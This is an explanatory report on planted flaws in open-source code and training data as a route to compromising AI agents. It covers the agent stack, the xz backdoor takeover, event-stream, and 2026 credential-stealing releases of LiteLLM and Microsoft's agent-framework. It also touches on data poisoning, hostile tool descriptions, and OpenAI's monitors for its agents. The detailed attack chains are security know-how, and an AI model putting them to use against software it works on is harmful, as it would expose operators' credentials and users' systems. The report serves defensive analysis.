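# Planted flaws in open-source code and training data as a route to compromising AI agents

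## What an AI agent is built from and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, call online services and change files as well as write text. Like most modern software, agents are built largely from open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Many also load tools, written instructions and models that strangers have published. A planted flaw is a weakness or hidden function that someone deliberately puts into such material. In a well-known case outside AI, a trusted contributor put a backdoor (a planted flaw that gives its author hidden access) into the compression library xz, and a programmer discovered it in 2024. The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" as a separate category in its top ten risks for agents.

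*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six parts. A large language model does the reasoning, and a planning module turns a goal into a series of actions. A memory keeps information within one session or across many. Tools give access to resources such as browsers, databases and file systems, an interface connects the agent to other agents, and a runtime environment passes data between these parts and the outside world. The agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, a program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model uses that result to write its next request. Chu notes that tool results usually enter this text without a label showing how far to trust them.

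Only the model itself is new technology. The rest is mostly ordinary software, and it changes in the way that ordinary open-source software changes.

### One change, from a volunteer's computer to a running agent

Suppose a volunteer with no standing in a project notices that its small Python library for reading calendar files puts some appointments an hour off. She copies the code, corrects the error and sends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes or publish releases, decides whether to accept it. In a small project, one or two unpaid people may hold that right, and they may know the volunteer only by her account name and earlier work. The project's automatic tests pass, and the maintainer reads the twelve changed lines and accepts them. If the volunteer keeps sending good work, the maintainers may give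 her the same right. That would make her an insider, someone whom a project has knowingly given the right to change its code, data or releases.

An accepted change reaches users only after a maintainer makes a release, a numbered version of the package. The project's automated build pipeline tests the code, packages it and uploads it to a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The pipeline usually holds the publishing credentials, so whoever controls it can publish in the project's name. Nobody at the registry normally reads a release before it goes up.

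The calendar library is a dependency of other programs, meaning that they need it to run. The people who write an agent framework may never have heard of it, because their framework uses it only indirectly, through a scheduling package. This makes the library a transitive dependency of the framework. When the company that operates the agent next builds its software, an installer fetches the newest allowed version of every direct and transitive dependency, unless the company has fixed exact versions in a lockfile. When the company then starts the agent, the volunteer's twelve lines run inside it, normally with the same rights as the rest of the program. One maintainer has read those lines, but possibly nobody at the company has.

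Dependency trees are large. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites an older count by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that anyone who installs an average npm package relies on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. *Setup Complete* also reports that developers mostly judge these dependencies by reputation and do not review the code. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) treats every maintainer account in a tree as a separate point of trust, because someone who took over the account could insert code into downstream programs.

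*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. In all, the stack contains about 392 million lines of code. It covers everything from data collection and training to serving a finished model, so a single agent would load only part of it. These figures don't measure how many of the packages have careless maintainers or how many an attacker could realistically get into.

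### The layers of the stack

The agent stack is everything a deployed agent depends on, including the systems that build and release its parts. Who can propose changes and who can approve them varies by layer.

| Layer | What it does | Who can contribute | Who decides what gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System libraries | Provide basic functions such as compression and encryption | Anyone, by pull request | The library's maintainers, then the people who assemble the operating system |
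| Packages | Provide ready-made functions for other programs | Anyone, by pull request or by publishing a new package | Maintainers of existing packages; for new ones, the developer who installs them |
| Agent framework | Runs the loop of model requests and tool calls | Anyone, by pull request | The framework's maintainers, often employees of one company |
| Model gateway | Passes requests on to one or more model providers | Anyone, by pull request, if the gateway is open source | The gateway's maintainers |
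| Tools and MCP servers | Give the agent actions and data | Anyone able to write and publish one | The developer or user who connects them |
| Skills | Give written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts | Anyone able to share a folder | The developer or user who installs them |
| Model weights | Hold the learned numbers that determine the model's output | The provider's staff; for open models, anyone who publishes an altered copy | The provider, or the operator who picks an open model |
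| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Anyone who writes on the public web, paid annotators, sometimes users | The model's developer, largely through automatic filters |
| Build pipeline | Tests, packages and publishes the software | The project's maintainers and the authors of the components it runs | The project's administrators |

The calendar example describes how a change gets into a system library, a package, a framework or an open-source gateway. A gateway such as LiteLLM still needs particular attention because it often holds the keys to a company's accounts with several model providers. Operators rarely assemble these lower layers by hand. They start from a container image, a bundle of system libraries and packages that may itself build on other images. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the finished image contains the dependencies of every image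 beneath it, and that no single file declares them all. An operator who wants to know what an agent runs on may therefore have to reconstruct the list.

Many tools reach an agent through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Package managers handle how programs declare, find and establish trust in ordinary dependencies. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) finds no equivalent for MCP servers, so each application follows its own conventions. Whoever writes an MCP server can also influence the agent in a way that a calendar library's author can't, because the server supplies names and descriptions of its tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that these directly affect how the agent plans and which tools it calls. A skill consists largely of such text. *AgentFlow*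 (2026) describes a supply chain in which agents can discover, install and call third-party tools, MCP servers and skills while running, so the "developer or user" in the table's last column doesn't cover every case.

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish files whose behaviour is written in explicit logic, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained files, such as model weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspecting them. No one can read billions of learned numbers the way the maintainer could read the volunteer's twelve lines. A model made by merging several others also inherits from all of them. Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public store for open models, that ran such code on any machine that loaded them.

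More people contribute to training data than to any other part of an agent. A web crawl collects pages from people who do not know they are supplying a model, and those pages can change without a new version number to alert the developer. Some developers also train on records of how people use their products, including users' ratings. Data poisoning means adding material to the data to change how the trained model behaves.

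Few people contribute to the build pipeline, but it may hold credentials for package registries, model registries and the machines that run the finished product. If an attacker controls the pipeline, the malicious version will have valid signatures because the legitimate system produced it.

### What a deployed agent holds

OpenAI's Dots, a current example, are personal agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts its owner connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents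 in ChatGPT*). It also remembers past conversations and decisions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Meta's competing agent, Muse, also has access to email, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

Since 2 December, a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with its owner's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, explains that the owner approves each login and that the model never sees passwords from the password manager 1Password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires. This arrangement protects the password better than the account, since anyone who controls a signed-in browser can usually act as the owner without the password.

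Agents for programmers and companies tend to have other kinds of access. Many can run commands. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, which describes an earlier product, lists a terminal where the agent can type commands, along with a browser and direct access to other services' programming interfaces. The program that runs a company's own agent can often reach keys to databases or cloud accounts. OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots that an employer gives an identity and credentials for one job, such as processing invoices.

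OpenAI limits what dots may do. When a dot looks for useful work without an assignment, it can read from the owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. At other times, actions that could affect accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. The dot asks before it permanently deletes data or installs software. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that owners can add rules that block particular actions and that OpenAI leaves password changes to them. These descriptions come mostly from OpenAI and do not establish how often the safeguards work.

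Checks on an agent's actions are more likely to catch some planted flaws than others. A flaw in a skill, a tool description or the model's weights does harm by changing the actions the model requests, so a check may catch the request. A flaw in a package can act as soon as the program using it runs, without any request from the model. What it can reach then depends on that program's permissions.

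### The argument in four premises

Chu assigns no trust to people who supply packages, models and tools, yet says the layer of the stack they supply treats whatever an operator installs as benign. The argument that agents are exposed to planted flaws starts from this mismatch and has four premises. An attempt to plant a flaw succeeds only if all four hold for that attempt.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders who catch one look for others like it, and nobody knows the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The calculation shows only that the argument can be sound even if most attempts fail.

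The access premise is that unvetted people can come to supply the code and data that agents run on. They might earn a maintainer's trust, publish a new tool or write a web page that ends up in training data. An objection is that, although it is easy to propose a contribution, maintainers of the components agents use most may seldom accept a stranger's work without close review.

An attacker can hide a planted flaw well enough to pass the checks. But anyone can read open-source code or scan it automatically, and the attacker cannot control who does.

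Spread means that the flaw reaches deployed agents before anyone finds it. For a bad release, spread depends on the exposure window, the time between publication and removal. Operators who pin exact versions in a lockfile do not receive a new release until they choose to update, and by then the registry may have removed a bad one.

The last premise, effect, is that the flaw, once planted, makes the agent do harm or give up what it holds. Even a successful intruder may find little to take if the agent has few permissions and must ask a person before using the dangerous ones.

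## The trusted contributor who turns hostile

An attacker who wants to plant a flaw in open-source code can try to get a single change past a maintainer or to become a maintainer. The second route makes the attacker an insider, someone to whom the project has granted rights over its code, data or releases. A person can be an insider even if the project doesn't know their real name and even if they meant no harm when they received those rights.

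The xz backdoor, which came to light in March 2024, is the best-documented case of someone earning such rights and then abusing them.

### How a stranger came to run xz

Almost every Linux system includes xz. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software mostly alone and unpaid. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's code history, GitHub records and mailing list. They describe a quiet project with about ten active people in its chat channel, and think this made it attractive to an attacker.

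Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, reconstructed the takeover in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, a small file of editor settings. More patches followed, and Cox thinks they look fine even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first of them into the code in February 2022. But according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, the same account had replaced a function in another library, libarchive, with a less secure one in 2021, and nobody noticed at the time.

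In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and other things had limited his "ability to care", and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin pass one of the two versions to someone else. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

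Kumar and Ens were probably invented, mainly because the complaints served Jia Tan so well. Cox cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Przymus and Durieux count eight new people on the mailing list in this phase, six of whom were active only then, but they found no direct link between the accounts. A real person with a new email address would leave the same traces.

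By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was adding changes to the code directly. Collin made his last release before the attack in January 2023. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to that March, less than 17 months after Jia Tan submitted the editor settings, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Jia Tan also became the contact for bugs that Google's automated testing service found, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a place Jia Tan controlled.

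Much of this was dull work that a tired maintainer would gladly hand over. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code, answered users' questions and announced releases. Of the 1,020 commits (recorded changes) in their dataset, only eight contained malicious code. They conclude that such a person is very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer. Jia Tan's new standing also began to carry over into other projects. On 20 March 2024, Collin asked the Linux kernel developers to list both him and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code there.

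Most of Jia Tan's early work was good, so close review of strangers' contributions would not have kept the attacker out. Through that work Jia Tan gained the right to make releases, and could then include things in a release that nobody else had reviewed.

### The backdoor and its discovery

SSH is the standard way to log in to a Linux server remotely. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. OpenSSH, the usual SSH server program, doesn't itself use xz. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to report to the system's service manager, and the modified version loads xz indirectly. The attacker therefore reached the login program through a transitive dependency. An intruder with this access could probably have read the keys of any agent on the server without interacting with its model.

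The public code repository did not contain the whole backdoor, so a reviewer who read only the repository could not have found the complete attack. Distributions often build software from a release archive, a file that the maintainer packages for each version. These archives normally include some build files that are missing from the repository, so a difference between the two is not suspicious in itself. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of the hidden code to the repository, disguised as test data. The archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day, also contained an altered build script that activated the code. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, says that this trigger was never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without it. Jia Tan was authorized to sign the archives and did so.

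Jia Tan then had to get the new version into distributions. Debian added it to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. By then, Red Hat's distributions had begun to show memory errors in xz, and Jia Tan answered with a misleading fix and a new version, 5.6.1. Developers of the service manager had also just accepted a change that stopped it from loading xz, apparently as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

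On 25 March a "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to take version 5.6.1. Someone using the same name had contributed a performance improvement to xz in June 2023, and the backdoor later relied on it. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist site, reports that two more unknown accounts supported the request. When a Debian contributor objected to someone other than the package's maintainer making such a large update, one of these accounts replied that this was no time for a "policy debate". Debian updated the package on 27 March.

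Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, stopped it a day later. He had noticed SSH logins using a lot of processor time on a Debian test system. A failed login took about 0.3 seconds before the change and 0.8 seconds after it, according to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to xz itself. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, adding that he was not a security researcher.

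The exposure lasted 33 days, from the release of 5.6.0 to Debian's rollback. Freund reported that few distributions had adopted the bad versions, and mostly in pre-release editions. *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's (CNCF) catalogue of attacks, lists Fedora, Debian, Kali, openSUSE and Arch among the distributions that carried them. The backdoor wouldn't have worked on Arch, however, because Arch doesn't modify OpenSSH in the way the attack needed. Przymus and Durieux know of no use of the backdoor, and FOSS Force (2026) wrote in July that there were still no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation. The attacker had gained all the access the plan required but didn't have enough time to spread the backdoor widely.

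Copies of the bad versions lasted much longer than 33 days. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor in more than 35 container images on Docker Hub, a public store for such images (*Persistent Risk*, 2025). Twelve were Debian's own, and other people had built the rest on top of those, including one for running GitHub build jobs. Binarly checked only a small part of the store, and only Debian's images and those built directly on them, so the true number is probably higher.

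Debian declined to remove its images. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that Debian regards them as "historical artifacts". The practical danger is small because, as Binarly acknowledges, only the holder of the secret key could use the backdoor, and only against a container running an SSH server within reach. Still, the images show a drawback of pinning versions, since an operator who has pinned a bad one keeps it until someone checks.

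### What is known about Jia Tan

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind the account. The Intercept (2024) put questions to both Jia Tan and Collin and received no reply. Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, argues that their identity may never become public.

The operation took skill and more than two years of patience, which rules out a casual vandal but little else. Schneier on Security argues that the sophistication of both the code and the takeover points to a state, though a small criminal group or one determined programmer might also have had the necessary skill and patience.

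The timing of the work is weaker evidence still. Securelist cites a researcher who found that Jia Tan made the malicious commits outside the account's usual hours. This might mean that a second person was using the account, that a team was sharing the job, or that Jia Tan was in a hurry. But the commit times come from the contributor's own computer, and Down (2024) objected on a security mailing list, in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, that nobody validates them. Anyone careful enough to invent supporters could also have faked the times.

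Securelist offers three explanations for the whole case. A small team may have run all the accounts, or one person may have. Or Jia Tan may have been a genuine volunteer whom others manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens had complained two years before by coincidence. The third explanation is unlikely because Hans Jansen supplied a useful piece of code in June 2023 and returned nine months later to promote the bad release. If Jansen belonged to the operation, it began well before 2024. The explanation is still possible because Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the 2023 contribution was an honest improvement.

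It doesn't matter much for the access premise which explanation is right. Collin didn't know who controlled the account when he gave it the right to publish xz, and users knew no more than he did.

### Insiders and similar attackers

An outsider can produce the same kind of malicious release by breaking into a trusted contributor's account. In July 2018, someone got into an npm publisher's account and issued a malicious update of a popular package. The update tried to collect other users' access tokens, the codes that let a program act for an account. npm's *Incident report* estimates that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts but says npm found no evidence that any were taken or used. Thieves have also stolen publishing credentials for AI packages. Better account security helps against such thefts but not against an insider who logs in normally. Freund considered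 a break-in as an explanation for xz but found it less likely, because Jia Tan had been discussing the supposed fixes with other developers for weeks.

Someone who publishes a lookalike package has no rights in the real project. In 2017, npm removed a package called crossenv, which imitated the popular cross-env and sent its publisher the settings of any computer that installed it, often including passwords and keys. The maintainers of cross-env could not have found the fake by reviewing their own code, and only the person choosing the package could have caught the mistake.

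An owner who sabotages their own project is closer to an insider. In January 2022, Marak Squires released versions of his JavaScript packages colors and faker that broke programs depending on them. He falls outside the wording of the definition because he had created both packages, so nobody had given him the right to publish them. The difference matters little to users, but it matters to the access premise, which concerns people who start without any rights and acquire them. His case is evidence that trusted people can do damage, but not of how easily an attacker could become trusted.

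The event-stream case of 2018 is a harder test of the definition. Event-stream was a popular JavaScript package whose author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. When a stranger offered to help, Tarr gave him publishing rights. On 9 September the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a second package, which turned out to be malicious. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code affected only developers of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. It reached Copay's users through those developers, and was meant to steal the keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm learned of the malicious package and removed it on 26 November, 78 days after event-stream began to depend on it.

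CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* estimates that about 12 million downloads contained the malicious code. The download count is a poor measure of the harm, because the code did nothing on most of the machines that received it. But Copay first denied, then had to confirm, that several public versions of its app contained the code.

In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr wrote that he had shared publishing rights before, that this was common practice, and that the stranger seemed to be "actually trying to help me". He added that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

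The stranger who took over event-stream was an insider by the definition, because Tarr granted the right knowingly, just as Collin did. CNCF classes both attacks as the work of a malicious maintainer. But Jia Tan did useful work for more than a year to earn the right, whereas the new owner of event-stream got it from someone happy to be rid of the job. A defence that relies on a long record of good contributions might have stopped the event-stream attacker but would not have stopped Jia Tan.

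### Bribery, coercion and double roles

Suppose a maintainer who has served a project honestly for ten years plants a flaw after someone offers money or threatens the maintainer's family. This person is also an insider, because the definition depends on having the right to make changes, whatever the original motive for seeking it. The case matters for choosing defences because a background check at the time of promotion would have found nothing wrong with a maintainer who was still honest. Knowing the maintainer's real name, which nobody had for Jia Tan, would not have revealed the later attack either.

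Rules that apply to every change, whoever makes it, deal with this case better. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a record of a discussion among companies about software supply chains, reports that one participant's organisation assumes any commit could be malicious, and that others agreed. Another participant suggested penalties to deter attackers. Penalties might deter a maintainer whose identity is known, but they would hardly have deterred Jia Tan, whose real identity is still unknown.

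An AI company's employee who also contributes to outside open-source projects raises a different difficulty, because she can be an insider at the company and an outsider to a project. Freund, who works for Microsoft and develops PostgreSQL, is an ordinary example of someone with both roles. An engineer who sends a pull request to a library where she has no special rights is an outsider there, but she becomes an insider in both places if the library's maintainers give her the right to accept changes.

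A flaw she planted in the library would reach her employer, like every other user, as an ordinary outside update, so the company's rules for approving code might never apply to it. Other users may trust her because she works for a well-known company, but the company has probably assessed her for her job, not for her work on the library.

People who buy software already have trouble judging this. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), which records a similar discussion among government participants, reports that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the code and the process that delivered it. In both cases, the participants wanted to know who had taken part. For a library with hundreds of contributors, a list of names would technically answer that question, but such a list would have included Jia Tan in 2024 and would not have shown whom to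 trust.

### Whether xz is a single case

Cox described the xz attack as apparently the first serious known supply chain attack on widely used open-source software. If he is right, the argument that deployed agents face hostile insiders has only one strong example. Event-stream weakens this point a little, since it was also widely used and its attacker was also an insider, but that attack targeted one company's customers, while the xz attack targeted the login system of most Linux servers. Millions of packages have changed hands or gained new maintainers without any known attack.

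The reply is that successful attacks would stay hidden. Schneier on Security argues that because the discovery was so lucky, such operations have probably succeeded before. This argument has some merit. If every operation has the same chance of becoming public, the expected number of known cases is the number of operations multiplied by that chance. The result is one known case for two operations with a 50% chance of discovery, and also for fifty operations with a 2% chance. Without an independent estimate of that chance, we can't infer the number of attacks from the number of known cases.

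The xz backdoor was found by luck, which is some evidence that d is low. Freund was measuring something else when he noticed the delay. The event-stream attack came to light similarly, after a developer looked into an odd warning message caused by the malicious code. Routine review caught neither attack, and both were discovered because the attackers made technical mistakes. An attacker who made fewer mistakes might well have escaped notice.

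But the luck is easy to overstate. Freund was one of several people seeing symptoms. Gentoo users had reported crashes within a day of the first bad release, though apparently from an unintentional bug in the same version, and Red Hat's memory errors came from the backdoor itself. If the release had reached millions of servers, many more people would have had a reason to investigate the slow logins. It was lucky that somebody found the backdoor before it spread, but we can infer less from Freund's discovery about whether it could have stayed secret for years.

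The reply also has the weakness that no evidence could count against it if every year without a known attack is taken as a sign that attacks are well hidden. A fair test would require people to search for such attacks. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that, despite the attention to Jia Tan, nobody had yet tried to detect similar behaviour in other projects automatically. Until somebody does this on a large scale, the lack of further known cases is only weak evidence that no others exist, and it doesn't support the claim that there are many.

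In April 2024, two weeks after Freund's disclosure, two foundations that support open-source projects published a warning by Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. The OpenJS Foundation had received a series of similar emails under different names. The sender or senders urged it to fix critical vulnerabilities in a popular JavaScript project, without saying what these were, and asked to become maintainers despite little earlier involvement. The foundation did not give them access. Its staff also noticed a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects it did not host, and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

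The warning makes it more likely that someone else has tried the approach used on xz, but it doesn't establish that anyone succeeded. It doesn't even establish that the senders meant harm, because they never got far enough to submit malicious code. Some may have been sincere but clumsy, or may have wanted the prestige of running a famous project. The staff were also reading these emails just after xz, when any pushy stranger would have looked like Jia Tan. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam write that xz "may not be an isolated incident", which Securelist strengthened to "highly likely" when it reported their warning.

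How far the xz case applies to AI agents depends on which part of the agent stack an attacker targets. Przymus and Durieux caution that xz, a critical library with very few maintainers, may not resemble other projects. An agent framework maintained by a team at one company is much harder to attack this way, because a newcomer would have to win over a paid team with its own hiring process. But the framework may depend on hundreds of small packages, and an attacker could search them for another maintainer like Collin or Tarr. Nobody has counted how many of these packages have a single maintainer who would welcome a stranger's help.

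## Compromised packages in AI agent software

Whoever controlled the Jia Tan account spent more than a year earning the right to publish xz. In 2026, attackers got malicious code into two widely used pieces of agent software much faster. They attacked LiteLLM, the gateway that passes requests to model providers, in March and October, both times by stealing other people's publishing access. In November, someone released two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package, and Microsoft has not explained how they did it.

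### LiteLLM in March 2026

An operator can run LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other programs depend on it. The security company Integrity360 lists several, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands and the browser-control tool Browser-Use.

The attack started in a different project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run in their build pipelines to look for known security holes. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP used a configuration mistake in Trivy's automation to steal an access token. Three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to attach malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of the Trivy component for GitHub's build service. Anyone with enough rights over a project can move its labels, so even projects that specified a version by its label could receive the malicious code.

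LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in the pipeline. It didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

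The attackers used those credentials to upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The public code repository never contained the malicious code, so LiteLLM's reviewers could not have found it there. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and any secrets in a program's settings. An operator could have all of these stolen even if the agent's model made no unusual requests.

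A bug in the malware exposed the theft. Trend Micro, another security company, reports that the bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the host machine stopped working. Without it, the malware might have gone on collecting secrets for much longer. That evening, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, forwarded the first user reports to a public security mailing list and connected them with the break-in at Trivy (Coopersmith, 2026, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*).

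The maintainers and the registry disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's notice and its executives give about 40 minutes. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and telnyx (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload to the quarantine, which stops people from installing a package. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would have produced only about 70,000 downloads even if every installation had fetched a bad version. LiteLLM is also more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, warning everyone who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI before 16:00 UTC that day.

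PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations during the attack did not specify a version and so received the newest one. Operators who had specified an older version were not affected, nor were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which was built using exact, preset versions of its packages.

It's harder to say how many people the attack harmed. Download counts are a poor measure, because one build server may download the same package many times a day and another may hold nothing worth stealing. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. That estimate covers what the thieves could have taken, and is little guide to how much of it they used.

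### LiteLLM again in October

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff promised to separate the pipeline's steps, use short-lived credentials and sign releases so that users could check their origin. Seven months later, an attacker got past the release process by taking over the account that controlled it.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traces the second attack to an accidentally leaked master key. The key belonged to the company's experimental platform, on which AI agents wrote code and submitted pull requests. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the key went into a public repository. Staff soon noticed and removed the file. They also recorded that they had to cancel the exposed keys, but they never cancelled the master key.

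On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token only to propose changes, but the company had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation and gave control over every repository in it. The attacker did not have to deceive the agents or their model to get this access.

The attacker then collected the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers. Normally, an authorised engineer starts each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen account and approved it with another.

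An attacker who controls more than one account can satisfy a two-person rule of this kind. The stricter rule might have helped, since nobody can steal a physical device over the internet, but Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to turn the rule off. The attacker had already done something similar at an earlier step, after proposing a change to the repository that controls releases and failing to get the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restriction. Wang thinks the attacker preferred the engineers' accounts where possible because changing the rules leaves conspicuous traces in the logs.

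LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing it at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people who could remove them. Socket, a security company, published a public warning, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), while the images were still available.

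Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels for the newest and the stable container images both pointed to malicious images. The official image had protected its users in March, but in October it was one of the ways the malicious code reached them. LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed the release, so its valid signature gave users no warning.

The October version installed a backdoor and stole much the same data as the March versions. Cornelißen reports that it also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools, and the model providers' keys that LiteLLM stores in its database.

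There is better evidence in this case that someone used what the malware stole. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals who do this run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill, which is called "LLMjacking". When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Some may not have known of one, and a company that has only lost some money on its cloud bill has little reason to announce it.

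### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is open-source software for building agents. Its agent-framework package contains little code of its own and mainly installs the framework's other parts. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November, someone published a malicious version of the package, numbered 1.26.1.

SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the company, which scans new packages automatically, flagged the release after 22 minutes. PyPI had stopped offering it by 21:08, but the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 with the same malware under different file names. SafeDep flagged that version after four minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the exposure ended at roughly 21:20, about 45 minutes after it began. In *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, Read (2026) says only that both versions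 were gone by 21:30.

The malware looked mainly for access to Microsoft's Azure cloud and to build pipelines, along with keys for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also requested new access tokens from Azure and, in the second version, from GitHub. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found an error in one of these requests that would have made it fail. The malware could still reach secrets already stored on the machine.

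The thieves probably collected little data. According to Read, they sent it to a free online inbox that captured at most 50 submissions. People download agent-framework about 190,000 times a month, or roughly 200 times in an average 45 minutes, so a few dozen thefts are plausible. But each submission could contain working credentials for a company's cloud, and the right credentials from a single build server may let an attacker compromise another package.

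Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository and concluded that someone had probably built 1.26.1 outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. On 18 November, SafeDep reported that PyPI listed two maintainers for the package, Microsoft's own account and one called vibiret, which had joined PyPI on the day of the attack. Vibiret could also publish to five related projects, four of which agent-framework installs automatically. SafeDep suspects that vibiret uploaded the bad versions, but PyPI doesn't publish who uploads a file. It was unknown how the account had obtained its rights, and it still had them on 18 November.

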